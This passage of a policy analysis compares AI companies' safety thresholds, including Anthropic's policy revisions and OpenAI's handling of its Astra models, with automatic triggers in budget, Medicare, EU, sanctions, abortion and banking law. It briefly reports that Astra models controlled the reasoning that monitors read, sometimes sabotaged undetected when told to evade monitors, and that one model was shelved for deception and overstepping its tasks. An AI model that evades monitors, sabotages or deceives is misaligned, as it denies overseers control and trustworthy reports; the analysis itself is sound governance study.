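| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause and adds regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Probably slightly looser |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
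| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

The October 2024 change followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic methods for getting a model's best performance. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised, seemingly the most exact part of the original policy. Its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence, so it had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic volunteered this information and judged that none of these problems had created much risk.

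### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main misalignment risks in writing and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

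Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry.

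Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but evidence this uncertain persuaded few people. It also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

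The other reason was that the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers and thought that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level of security could therefore have meant pausing for years. Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it could have technically kept the promise by setting easy ones, but it decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

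That was more honest than quietly weakening the definition, but Anthropic still withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep. The company also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was a factor, according to Firstpost. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no such promise from an AI company is worth anything. The policy had always allowed for revisions, so Anthropic did not break its rules by changing them. But anyone who had relied on the promise to pause could no longer do so, including legislators who thought voluntary commitments made a law less urgent.

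### Meeting a threshold on expected progress

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with more disclosure. Anthropic would publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts would review the reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic did not yet have to get an outside review when it published the first report in February 2026, but METR reviewed it as part of a pilot.

METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Much of the other evidence came from internal tests and monitoring that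 the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In April, between the report and the review, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met when AI doubles the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate would then take only one. Some readers had thought the threshold might mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power, so a threshold based on their productivity would probably be met earlier.

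METR published two further assessments in November 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

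METR's estimate doesn't measure quite the same thing as the doubling in the policy. If AI accounts for 70 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times its earlier rate, short of a doubling. However, METR's comparison period was more recent than the policy's. If progress had already sped up by 2024, 1.7 times the newer rate might be more than double the older one. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities overall. Given these differences, a company could have argued that it hadn't met the threshold.

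On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amended version of the filing that a company makes before selling shares to the public. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. Including expected acceleration is sensible when a danger may grow quickly, because a company that waits to observe the acceleration has less time to respond. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can check a test result. The announcement also had much smaller consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier, because the company no longer had a commitment to pause.

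The public could not check much of the observed evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. This concern is reasonable, since spreading such methods could worsen the danger that the threshold is about, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets. METR had seen the redacted evidence and could still judge it independently, but everyone else has to trust METR.

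### Delays that no threshold required

On 30 November, nearly three weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no safety or security incident caused it. Anthropic plans to use the time to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

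Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Since he is asking Congress to slow the whole industry, the delay also helps his case. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training would otherwise have started on time.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei presented this as an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary wait is absurdly short. He calculates that if humans lose control after six more generations of models, the wait would delay that by only 84 days (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

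Even 84 days overstates the lost progress, as Häggström himself suspects, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. His figure assumes they make no progress. If a new model would make research 30 percent faster, waiting 14 days to use it sets research back by only about four days. Six such waits would set it back by about 25 days, and a single 90-day wait by about 27. The waits are more useful for examining each model before it starts influencing its successors than for slowing research. Häggström argues that Anthropic should wait longer, or stop altogether, whatever its rivals do.

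### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a stricter rule than anything in Anthropic's revised policy. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

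A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI had not specified them when it published this version of the framework in April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

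One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months later, on 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded after several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. OpenAI acted much faster than most of the government procedures discussed earlier would allow.

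OpenAI was already slowing down because of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. It had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models.

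OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. As evidence for the Critical rating, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI chose the higher rating even though it could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

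#### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt all further development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only some of the work. It could defend this by pointing out that on 7 August it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and that by 1 September it had new safeguards in place. But it announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were adequate. It therefore never officially considered a model both Critical and inadequately protected, which is the only situation in which the rule would have been a serious burden.

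The expected update to the framework was also late. OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, a month after restarting the large run, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The safeguards may well have been good, but outsiders had no finished standard to compare them with.

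OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. Under the framework, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The decision to release Astra was difficult. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model respected security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was harder to trick into helping with attacks. But it was also better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Monitoring, one of the main safeguards, had therefore become less reliable for the model that most needed it. An independent authority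 might still have approved the release, perhaps with more conditions.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, also has a Critical cyber rating. Under the framework, OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards, so a second model at the same level doesn't have to lead to another pause. That is reasonable if the safeguards work equally well on the new model. But according to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors in some tests.

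The framework contains another exception, which OpenAI did not cite when it released GPT-6 Astra. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause better than an unconditional exemption, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

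#### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

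This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of a bad test result. But the framework's High and Critical thresholds are based on capability, and GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour. The decision fits the framework's general approach, which lists good behaviour as one possible safeguard for a dangerous model. However, the framework gives no failure rate at which OpenAI must withhold a model. Outsiders could not have predicted from the text that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail, and they still cannot tell how much worse it was than the models OpenAI released.

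### Did the thresholds change what the companies did?

Thresholds may have made companies accept real burdens, or companies may have kept their thresholds when complying was easy and rewritten them when it became hard. Comparing what prompted each step helps to distinguish these explanations.

| Step | What prompted it | Did the written policy require it? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | A threshold it could not rule out | Yes, on a cautious reading | "Reasonable" |
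| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | No | Two weeks for some of its latest models |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | A threshold it could not rule out | Yes, and arguably a complete halt | Paused research, extra computing and a later release |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Not under a published threshold | One planned release |
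| Anthropic's training delay | No incident, according to Anthropic | No | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models in research | Concern about recursive self-improvement | No | 14 days per model |

The ASL-3 safeguards and the restrictions on Astra support the first reading. In both cases the company acted before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold, and it adopted protections that slowed its work or inconvenienced its customers. The costs to OpenAI seem to have been considerable, though it has not published a total. OpenAI cited both the threshold and the July attack, and their effects are hard to separate.

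Anthropic's account supports the second reading. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could manage, but when the next level looked impossible to reach alone, it gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI met its most demanding rule by deciding for itself when the rule applied and what would satisfy it. This could happen without either company acting in bad faith. A company that finds its policy unworkable will naturally revise it, and it is most likely to find the policy unworkable when following it is about to require major sacrifices.

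The second reading doesn't explain everything, since both companies also did things that no threshold required. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and delaying Anthropic's next models probably cost more than the ASL-3 safeguards did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, attributes slower releases to the company's stricter requirements. The companies seem willing to delay releases by weeks, and occasionally to drop a product, when their leaders are worried. But none of these steps held either company back long enough for a rival a few months behind to overtake it. The written thresholds probably did more to make the companies run tests and prepare safeguards than to make them stop.

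### What self-policing shows about binding law

The record covers only a handful of decisions by two companies, and it comes mostly from the companies themselves. It would omit any case in which a developer crossed a threshold and did not disclose it, or avoided the test that would have shown it. The record therefore probably makes company commitments look more effective than they are.

What happened to Anthropic's pause is weak evidence that a legal pause would fail. Anthropic blamed competition and a lack of effective regulation, and a national law could address both problems among domestic developers. Legislators could still face similar competitive pressure from other countries.

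A legal threshold would be no easier to measure than a voluntary one, however. Anthropic struggled to interpret ambiguous results from its biology tests, even though it knew its models better than any agency could. Both companies acted when they could no longer rule out the danger, and a law could adopt that standard. It suits responses like classifiers and better security, which are worth having even if the danger turns out not to be real. It would be harder to defend as grounds for a long halt in training, because the halt might never end if nobody could rule out the danger.

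The companies also hadn't specified their most demanding responses in advance. Anthropic postponed defining ASL-4, and OpenAI postponed defining safeguards for a Critical model. Both then had to write these definitions, or give up on them, when a lot of money depended on the result. A legislature could avoid this by specifying the strictest safeguards before any model needs them. If nobody yet knows what those safeguards should be, it could at least require an agency, rather than the developer, to decide when they are good enough.

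A law that only makes companies follow their own frameworks would have another weakness, because stricter enforcement gives companies more reason to promise little. California's SB 53 takes this approach, and Anthropic has a separate document for it, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in addition to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold set by the legislature would not depend on how much a company is willing to promise.

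A government could also see evidence that the public cannot. A law could give an agency the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and require the agency to publish its conclusion. Anthropic could then keep its research methods secret without also making the final decision on whether it had met the threshold.

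## How have automatic triggers in other laws fared?

Like AI companies, legislatures have often loosened a threshold when meeting it was about to hurt them. The US Congress did so with its budget rules, and European governments with a limit on deficits. Other triggers took effect as written, including one that restored UN sanctions on Iran. The cases differ in who measured the condition, how automatic the response was, who bore the burden and how the response could be undone.

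### Deficit targets that Congress kept moving

By 1985 the US federal deficit had reached $212 billion, and President Reagan and Congress could not agree on how to reduce it. Instead, they agreed on a law that would cut spending automatically if they kept failing. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. If the estimated deficit was too high, the President had to order a "sequester", a set of largely across-the-board cuts split equally between defence and other programmes.

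The law's sponsors hoped never to use the sequester. Phil Gramm, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), said the threat of one was meant to "force compromise and action". But the law exempted Social Security, food stamps and many other programmes, so their supporters had less reason to compromise, and any cuts would fall more heavily on the remaining programmes.

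The budget offices of Congress and the White House each estimated the deficit. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed their figures and issued a report that the President had to follow. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* in July 1986 because Congress could remove the comptroller general from office. The drafters had expected a challenge and included a fallback that let Congress enact the cuts itself. Congress did so within weeks, and the first year's cuts stayed in effect.

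Congress restored the automatic trigger in September 1987 by giving authority over it to the director of the White House budget office. The same law raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The table, in billions of dollars, draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*.

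| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Official estimate | Actual deficit | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | 220.5 | 221.2 | 11.7, the most the law allowed that year |
| 1987 | 144 | | 151 | About 149 | None |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 164 | 155.1 | 20, cancelled after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 145.5 | About 153 | None |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 116.1 | 220.4 | 16.1, later reduced to about 4.6 |

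The deficit exceeded its target every year, even after Congress loosened the targets. There were no cuts in 1987 or 1989 because the law allowed a $10 billion margin in those years and the deficit estimates fell just inside it. The 1989 estimate was only $0.5 billion below the level that would have triggered cuts.

The law relied on a deficit estimate made around the start of the fiscal year. The government could get below the deficit limit by selling assets or delaying payments, without improving its long-run finances. If the estimate proved too low, the law required no further cuts. In January 1990, weeks after Congress had reduced that year's cuts, the White House raised its estimate to $122 billion, above the $110 billion trigger level. The actual deficit was almost $100 billion higher than the new estimate, partly because of the cost of rescuing failed savings institutions.

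The deficit target for 1991 was $64 billion, but the estimated deficit was $147.3 billion. The law therefore required cuts of about $83 billion, four times as large as any previous sequester. Non-exempt defence programmes would have lost 34.7 percent of their spending, and other non-exempt programmes 31.6 percent. Congress suspended the sequester order while it negotiated with President George H. W. Bush, then cancelled it as part of a plan to reduce deficits by about $500 billion over five years.

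The plan effectively replaced the deficit targets with limits on Congress's own actions. It capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. A recession could raise the deficit without triggering cuts, because Congress would not have broken either rule.

Only two sequesters occurred under the new rules, both for 1991. One resulted from a drafting error, which Congress corrected. The other took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts. When larger cuts were approaching a decade later, Congress passed laws to prevent them. In December 2000 it told the White House budget office to reset a $10.5 billion overrun to zero, and in 2002 it set the balances for all remaining years to zero (Keith 2004, *Budget Sequesters*).

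The original law failed to meet its targets, but the threat of cuts helped bring about the 1990 agreement and an earlier one in 1987 to save $76 billion over two years. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, credited the law with slowing the growth of inflation-adjusted federal spending from 4 percent a year between 1980 and 1985 to 1.4 percent. The end of Reagan's military build-up probably explains some of that slowdown.

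### Medicare cuts that grew with each postponement

A 1997 law set a target for spending on doctors' services by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The target rose roughly in line with the economy. If spending exceeded it, a formula lowered doctors' fees in later years until the programme had recovered the excess. Medicare's staff did the calculation, and the cut took effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

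Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate formula cut physician fees by 4.8 percent in 2002. Congress then overrode the formula with 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Some of these overrides lasted only a month. In June 2010, Congress passed a new override 25 days after the previous one had expired, and had to make it retroactive.

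Postponing the cuts made them larger. Suppose a programme may spend 100 a year but spends 105. If it must recover the first year's excess in the second, it can spend only 95, a cut of about 10 percent. If Congress waits until the fifth year, the programme has by then overspent by 20 and can spend only 80, a cut of about 24 percent. The real formula was more complicated and at first limited how far fees could fall in a year. From 2006, each override required the next fee to be calculated as though the override had never happened. Doctors therefore faced cuts of 27.4 percent in January 2012 and 21 percent in April 2015.

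Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015) notes that by then most observers understood that the cuts would never happen. Many doctors still worried. Repeal was difficult because official forecasts included the cuts, so abolishing them appeared to increase the deficit. In July 2012 Congress's budget office estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. It lowered that estimate to $138 billion in February 2013, after Medicare spending slowed.

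Congress finally repealed the formula in April 2015, with a Senate vote of 92 to 8 (Backer, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*, 2015). The replacement set small fixed increases for the first few years and added payments linked to the quality of care (Congressional Research Service, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)*, 2015).

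The formula almost never cut doctors' fees, but it had the lasting effect of making Congress look for savings when it might otherwise have borrowed. CRFB's *The Sustainable Growth Rate* (2015), from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, calculates that Congress had offset 98 percent of the postponements since 2004 with savings elsewhere. Some of these savings were gimmicks, and many were due years later.

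#### A cost board that never met

In 2010, while it was still overriding the doctors' formula, Congress created another trigger for Medicare. Each year, Medicare's chief actuary would determine whether projected spending per patient was growing faster than a target. If it was, a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board would propose savings, and the health secretary would have to carry them out unless Congress passed its own plan that saved at least as much. If the board made no proposal, perhaps because nobody had been appointed to it, the secretary would have to write one.

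The drafters also tried to make the board hard to abolish. They created a special procedure for ending the automatic process but let legislators use it only in 2017, and they required 60 votes in the Senate to consider smaller savings. But each chamber of Congress controls its own procedures, and the House switched off the board's special rules in 2013, 2015 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017).

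The trigger was never met. Official projections in 2015 and 2016 showed it being met in 2017, but costs then grew more slowly than expected and inflation was higher, so the next projection moved the date to 2021. A doctor had already challenged the board's constitutionality, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case because any harm to him depended on future events, which left the law's validity unsettled while the trigger remained unmet.

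Congress abolished the board in February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 (P.L. 115-123)* (2018). The board had never had any members. Its proposals could not ration care, raise premiums or reduce benefits, so hospitals, doctors and other providers would have borne much of the burden. Congress's budget office had estimated that repeal would add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending by 2027. The savings from keeping the board were uncertain and years away, and legislators could abolish it without taking anything from anyone already benefiting from it.

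The trigger worked as intended, since it was supposed to remain unmet while costs grew slowly. Congress removed the trigger before anyone could find out whether the response would work.

### France, Germany and the European deficit limit

One euro country's reckless budget can harm the others, so EU rules set a deficit limit of 3 percent of national output. Germany was the main advocate of the Stability and Growth Pact, which set deadlines for enforcing the limit. If a government ignored repeated warnings, the EU could require it to make an interest-free deposit, which could become a fine after two years.

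Crossing the limit started a procedure but did not by itself impose a penalty. The European Commission assessed the figures and recommended each step, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, voted on it. In 2003 the Council found that Germany and France had excessive deficits and told them what to do about it. By November the Commission had concluded that neither had done enough and recommended a formal notice, the last step before sanctions.

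On 25 November 2003 the Council failed to reach the required majority in either France's or Germany's case. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, attribute this to mutual support among governments that had excessive deficits or might soon have them. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case. The Council then declared both procedures suspended and accepted new promises from the two governments.

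The Commission and the Council differed only slightly on economic policy. The Commission itself had proposed giving France and Germany until 2005. It wanted France to reduce its deficit by 1 percent of national output in 2004 and Germany by 0.8 percent, while the Council accepted 0.8 percent for France and 0.6 percent for Germany. Dutzler and Hable think ministers resisted mainly because the next step would have been the pact's first sanctions.

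The Commission sued in the European Court of Justice and partly won in July 2004. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the suspension because the Council had invented a procedure that the rules did not allow. But it also held that a failure to reach a majority was not a decision the court could annul. Ministers could therefore stop the process by not casting enough votes for it.

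King (2004) reported in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that the European Commission had decided to wait until the autumn before making new recommendations, which the Council of the EU seemed free to ignore. The economist Daniel Gros told Voice of America that the Council still had "the last word" on fines, though it could no longer use any procedure it liked. Governments loosened the EU's Stability and Growth Pact in 2005.

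In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for some penalties, so that the Commission's proposal would stand unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it. This removed the obstacle of 2003, but a penalty still depended on the Commission's willingness to propose one. In 2016 the Commission proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and the Council agreed.

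### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council reversed the usual effect of the veto when it lifted most of its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. Normally, any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto new sanctions. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Resolution 2231 therefore let any state participating in the deal notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious breach. The earlier sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to continue it.

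Under the resolution, the complaining state's own belief that there had been a breach was enough to start the 30 days. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Iran's nuclear work, but neither they nor a court had to confirm the breach.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October, which gave them a reason to act then. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions also received four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

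Iran, Russia and China called the process invalid, arguing that the three European governments had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments under the deal. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in 2020 and that Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on uranium enrichment. No court has settled the question. Russia and China said they did not consider themselves bound, and UN sanctions depend on governments to enforce them. The EU restored its own sanctions on Iran within days.

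The United States had tried to use the same provision in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. It claimed it could still act as a participant because the resolution named it as one. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost every other government ignored the declaration. The provision had the same text both times and was self-executing on paper, but it had much more effect in 2025 because more governments accepted that the countries giving notice were entitled to do so.

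Undoing the 2025 outcome would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

### Abortion bans that waited for a court decision

In 1973 the US Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. Thirteen states later passed bans designed to take effect if the Court overturned that decision. South Dakota passed its ban in 2005 and Louisiana in 2006, more than 15 years before the Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022.

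Everyone could see that the main condition had been met, but the laws differed in what had to happen next.

| State | What had to happen after the decision | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, Louisiana, South Dakota | Nothing | Bans started on 24 June, though courts temporarily blocked the first two |
| Missouri | A finding by the attorney general, the governor or the legislature | The attorney general acted the same day |
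| Mississippi | The attorney general's finding, then 10 days | Ban started on 7 July |
| Idaho, Tennessee, Texas | 30 days from the Court's formal judgment | Bans started on 25 August |
| Wyoming | The governor's certification, then five days | A judge blocked the ban on the day it started |
| North Dakota | The attorney general's certification, then 30 days | A court blocked the ban before it could start |

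Small differences in wording changed when the bans took effect. The Supreme Court issues its formal judgment some time after its opinion, and in this case the gap was 32 days. The bans in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas were timed from the judgment, so they started about two months after the opinion rather than one. In North Dakota, the attorney general certified the ban within days of the opinion, but a judge ruled that he should have waited for the judgment, so he had to certify it again.

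Most of the officials who had to make findings under the abortion bans supported the bans and acted quickly. An opponent might have found reasons to delay. Missouri's law reduced that risk by letting any of three authorities make the finding. The bans mainly burdened women seeking abortions and the doctors and clinics that provided them.

Legislators passed some of these bans while *Roe* still blocked their enforcement, so they could put off thinking about difficult medical cases. Tennessee's law at first had no outright exception for an abortion needed to save a woman's life, only a defence that the doctor would have to prove at trial. The legislature added narrow exceptions in 2023, after the ban had taken effect.

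State legislatures could have repealed the abortion bans but mostly still supported them. Opponents turned to the courts and, where state law allowed it, to ballot measures. In Missouri, voters approved a constitutional right to abortion in November 2024.

### Bank rules that act on a late signal

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. The institutions' losses grew, and taxpayers bore much of the cost. In 1991 Congress limited this leniency with rules known as prompt corrective action, which require supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

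Banks calculate their capital under accounting rules, and supervisors check the figures. The law sorts banks into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. An undercapitalised bank must restrict its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2 percent of its assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to take control of the bank from its owners. They can choose another course if they document why it would be better.

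The rules have lasted since 1991, and supervisors used them heavily during the financial crisis that began in 2008. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through it. The process may still have prevented some failures, but it did not achieve its main aim of avoiding losses to the fund.

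The office explained that capital is a late indicator. A bank can make bad loans for years and still report healthy capital, because it records many of the losses only when borrowers stop paying. By the time its capital falls below the threshold, the bank may already have lost the money. The office recommended that regulators consider adding earlier warning signs.

The problem recurred at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Rising interest rates had greatly reduced the value of its bonds, but accounting rules let it leave most of that loss out of its capital. It still counted as well capitalised when customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed it the next morning. Its reported capital had not fallen far enough to trigger the mandatory steps.

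### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases. Its last column describes what happened to each trigger, regardless of whether the policy was good.

| Case | Who measured | How automatic was the response? | Who bore the cost? | How could it be undone? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets | Budget offices, then the comptroller general; from 1987 the White House budget office | Compulsory once the report was issued | Programmes without an exemption | Ordinary law | Loosened in 1987, replaced in 1990 |
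| Medicare doctors' fees | Medicare staff | Fully | Doctors | Ordinary law | One cut, 17 overrides, repeal |
| Medicare cost board | Medicare's chief actuary | Compulsory unless Congress found equal savings | Mainly hospitals, doctors and other providers | Ordinary law, despite special rules | Repealed before the trigger was met |
| EU deficit procedure, 2003 | European Commission | A vote at each step | The governments in breach | Failure to reach a majority | Stopped before sanctions |
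| UN sanctions on Iran | The state giving notice | Automatic after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue relief | Iran and its trading partners | New resolution, open to a veto | Took effect, but three governments dispute it |
| State abortion bans | Nobody, or a state official | Immediate in some states, after a certification or delay in others | Women seeking abortions, doctors and clinics | State law, courts or voters | Most took effect; courts blocked some |
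| Bank capital rules | Banks, with checks by supervisors | Mostly compulsory | Bank owners and, after failures, the insurance fund | Ordinary law, or a documented exception | Used, but often too late |

Making a response automatic did not protect it from people who had the power to stop it and wanted to. The formula for doctors' fees needed no official's approval, but Congress overrode it 17 times. Congress could undo its budget and Medicare triggers by ordinary legislation, and eventually it did. State legislatures had the same power over their abortion bans but mostly kept them. Russia and China wanted to stop the sanctions on Iran but could not, because the sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

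The people or countries that a trigger would hurt often had a say in the decision. France and Germany could vote on each other's cases, and doctors could lobby Congress, which also had to worry about their patients. Iran, however, had no vote in the Security Council. This difference probably helps explain the results, but seven cases are too few to separate the influence of those affected from other causes, such as changes in the economy or in which party held power.

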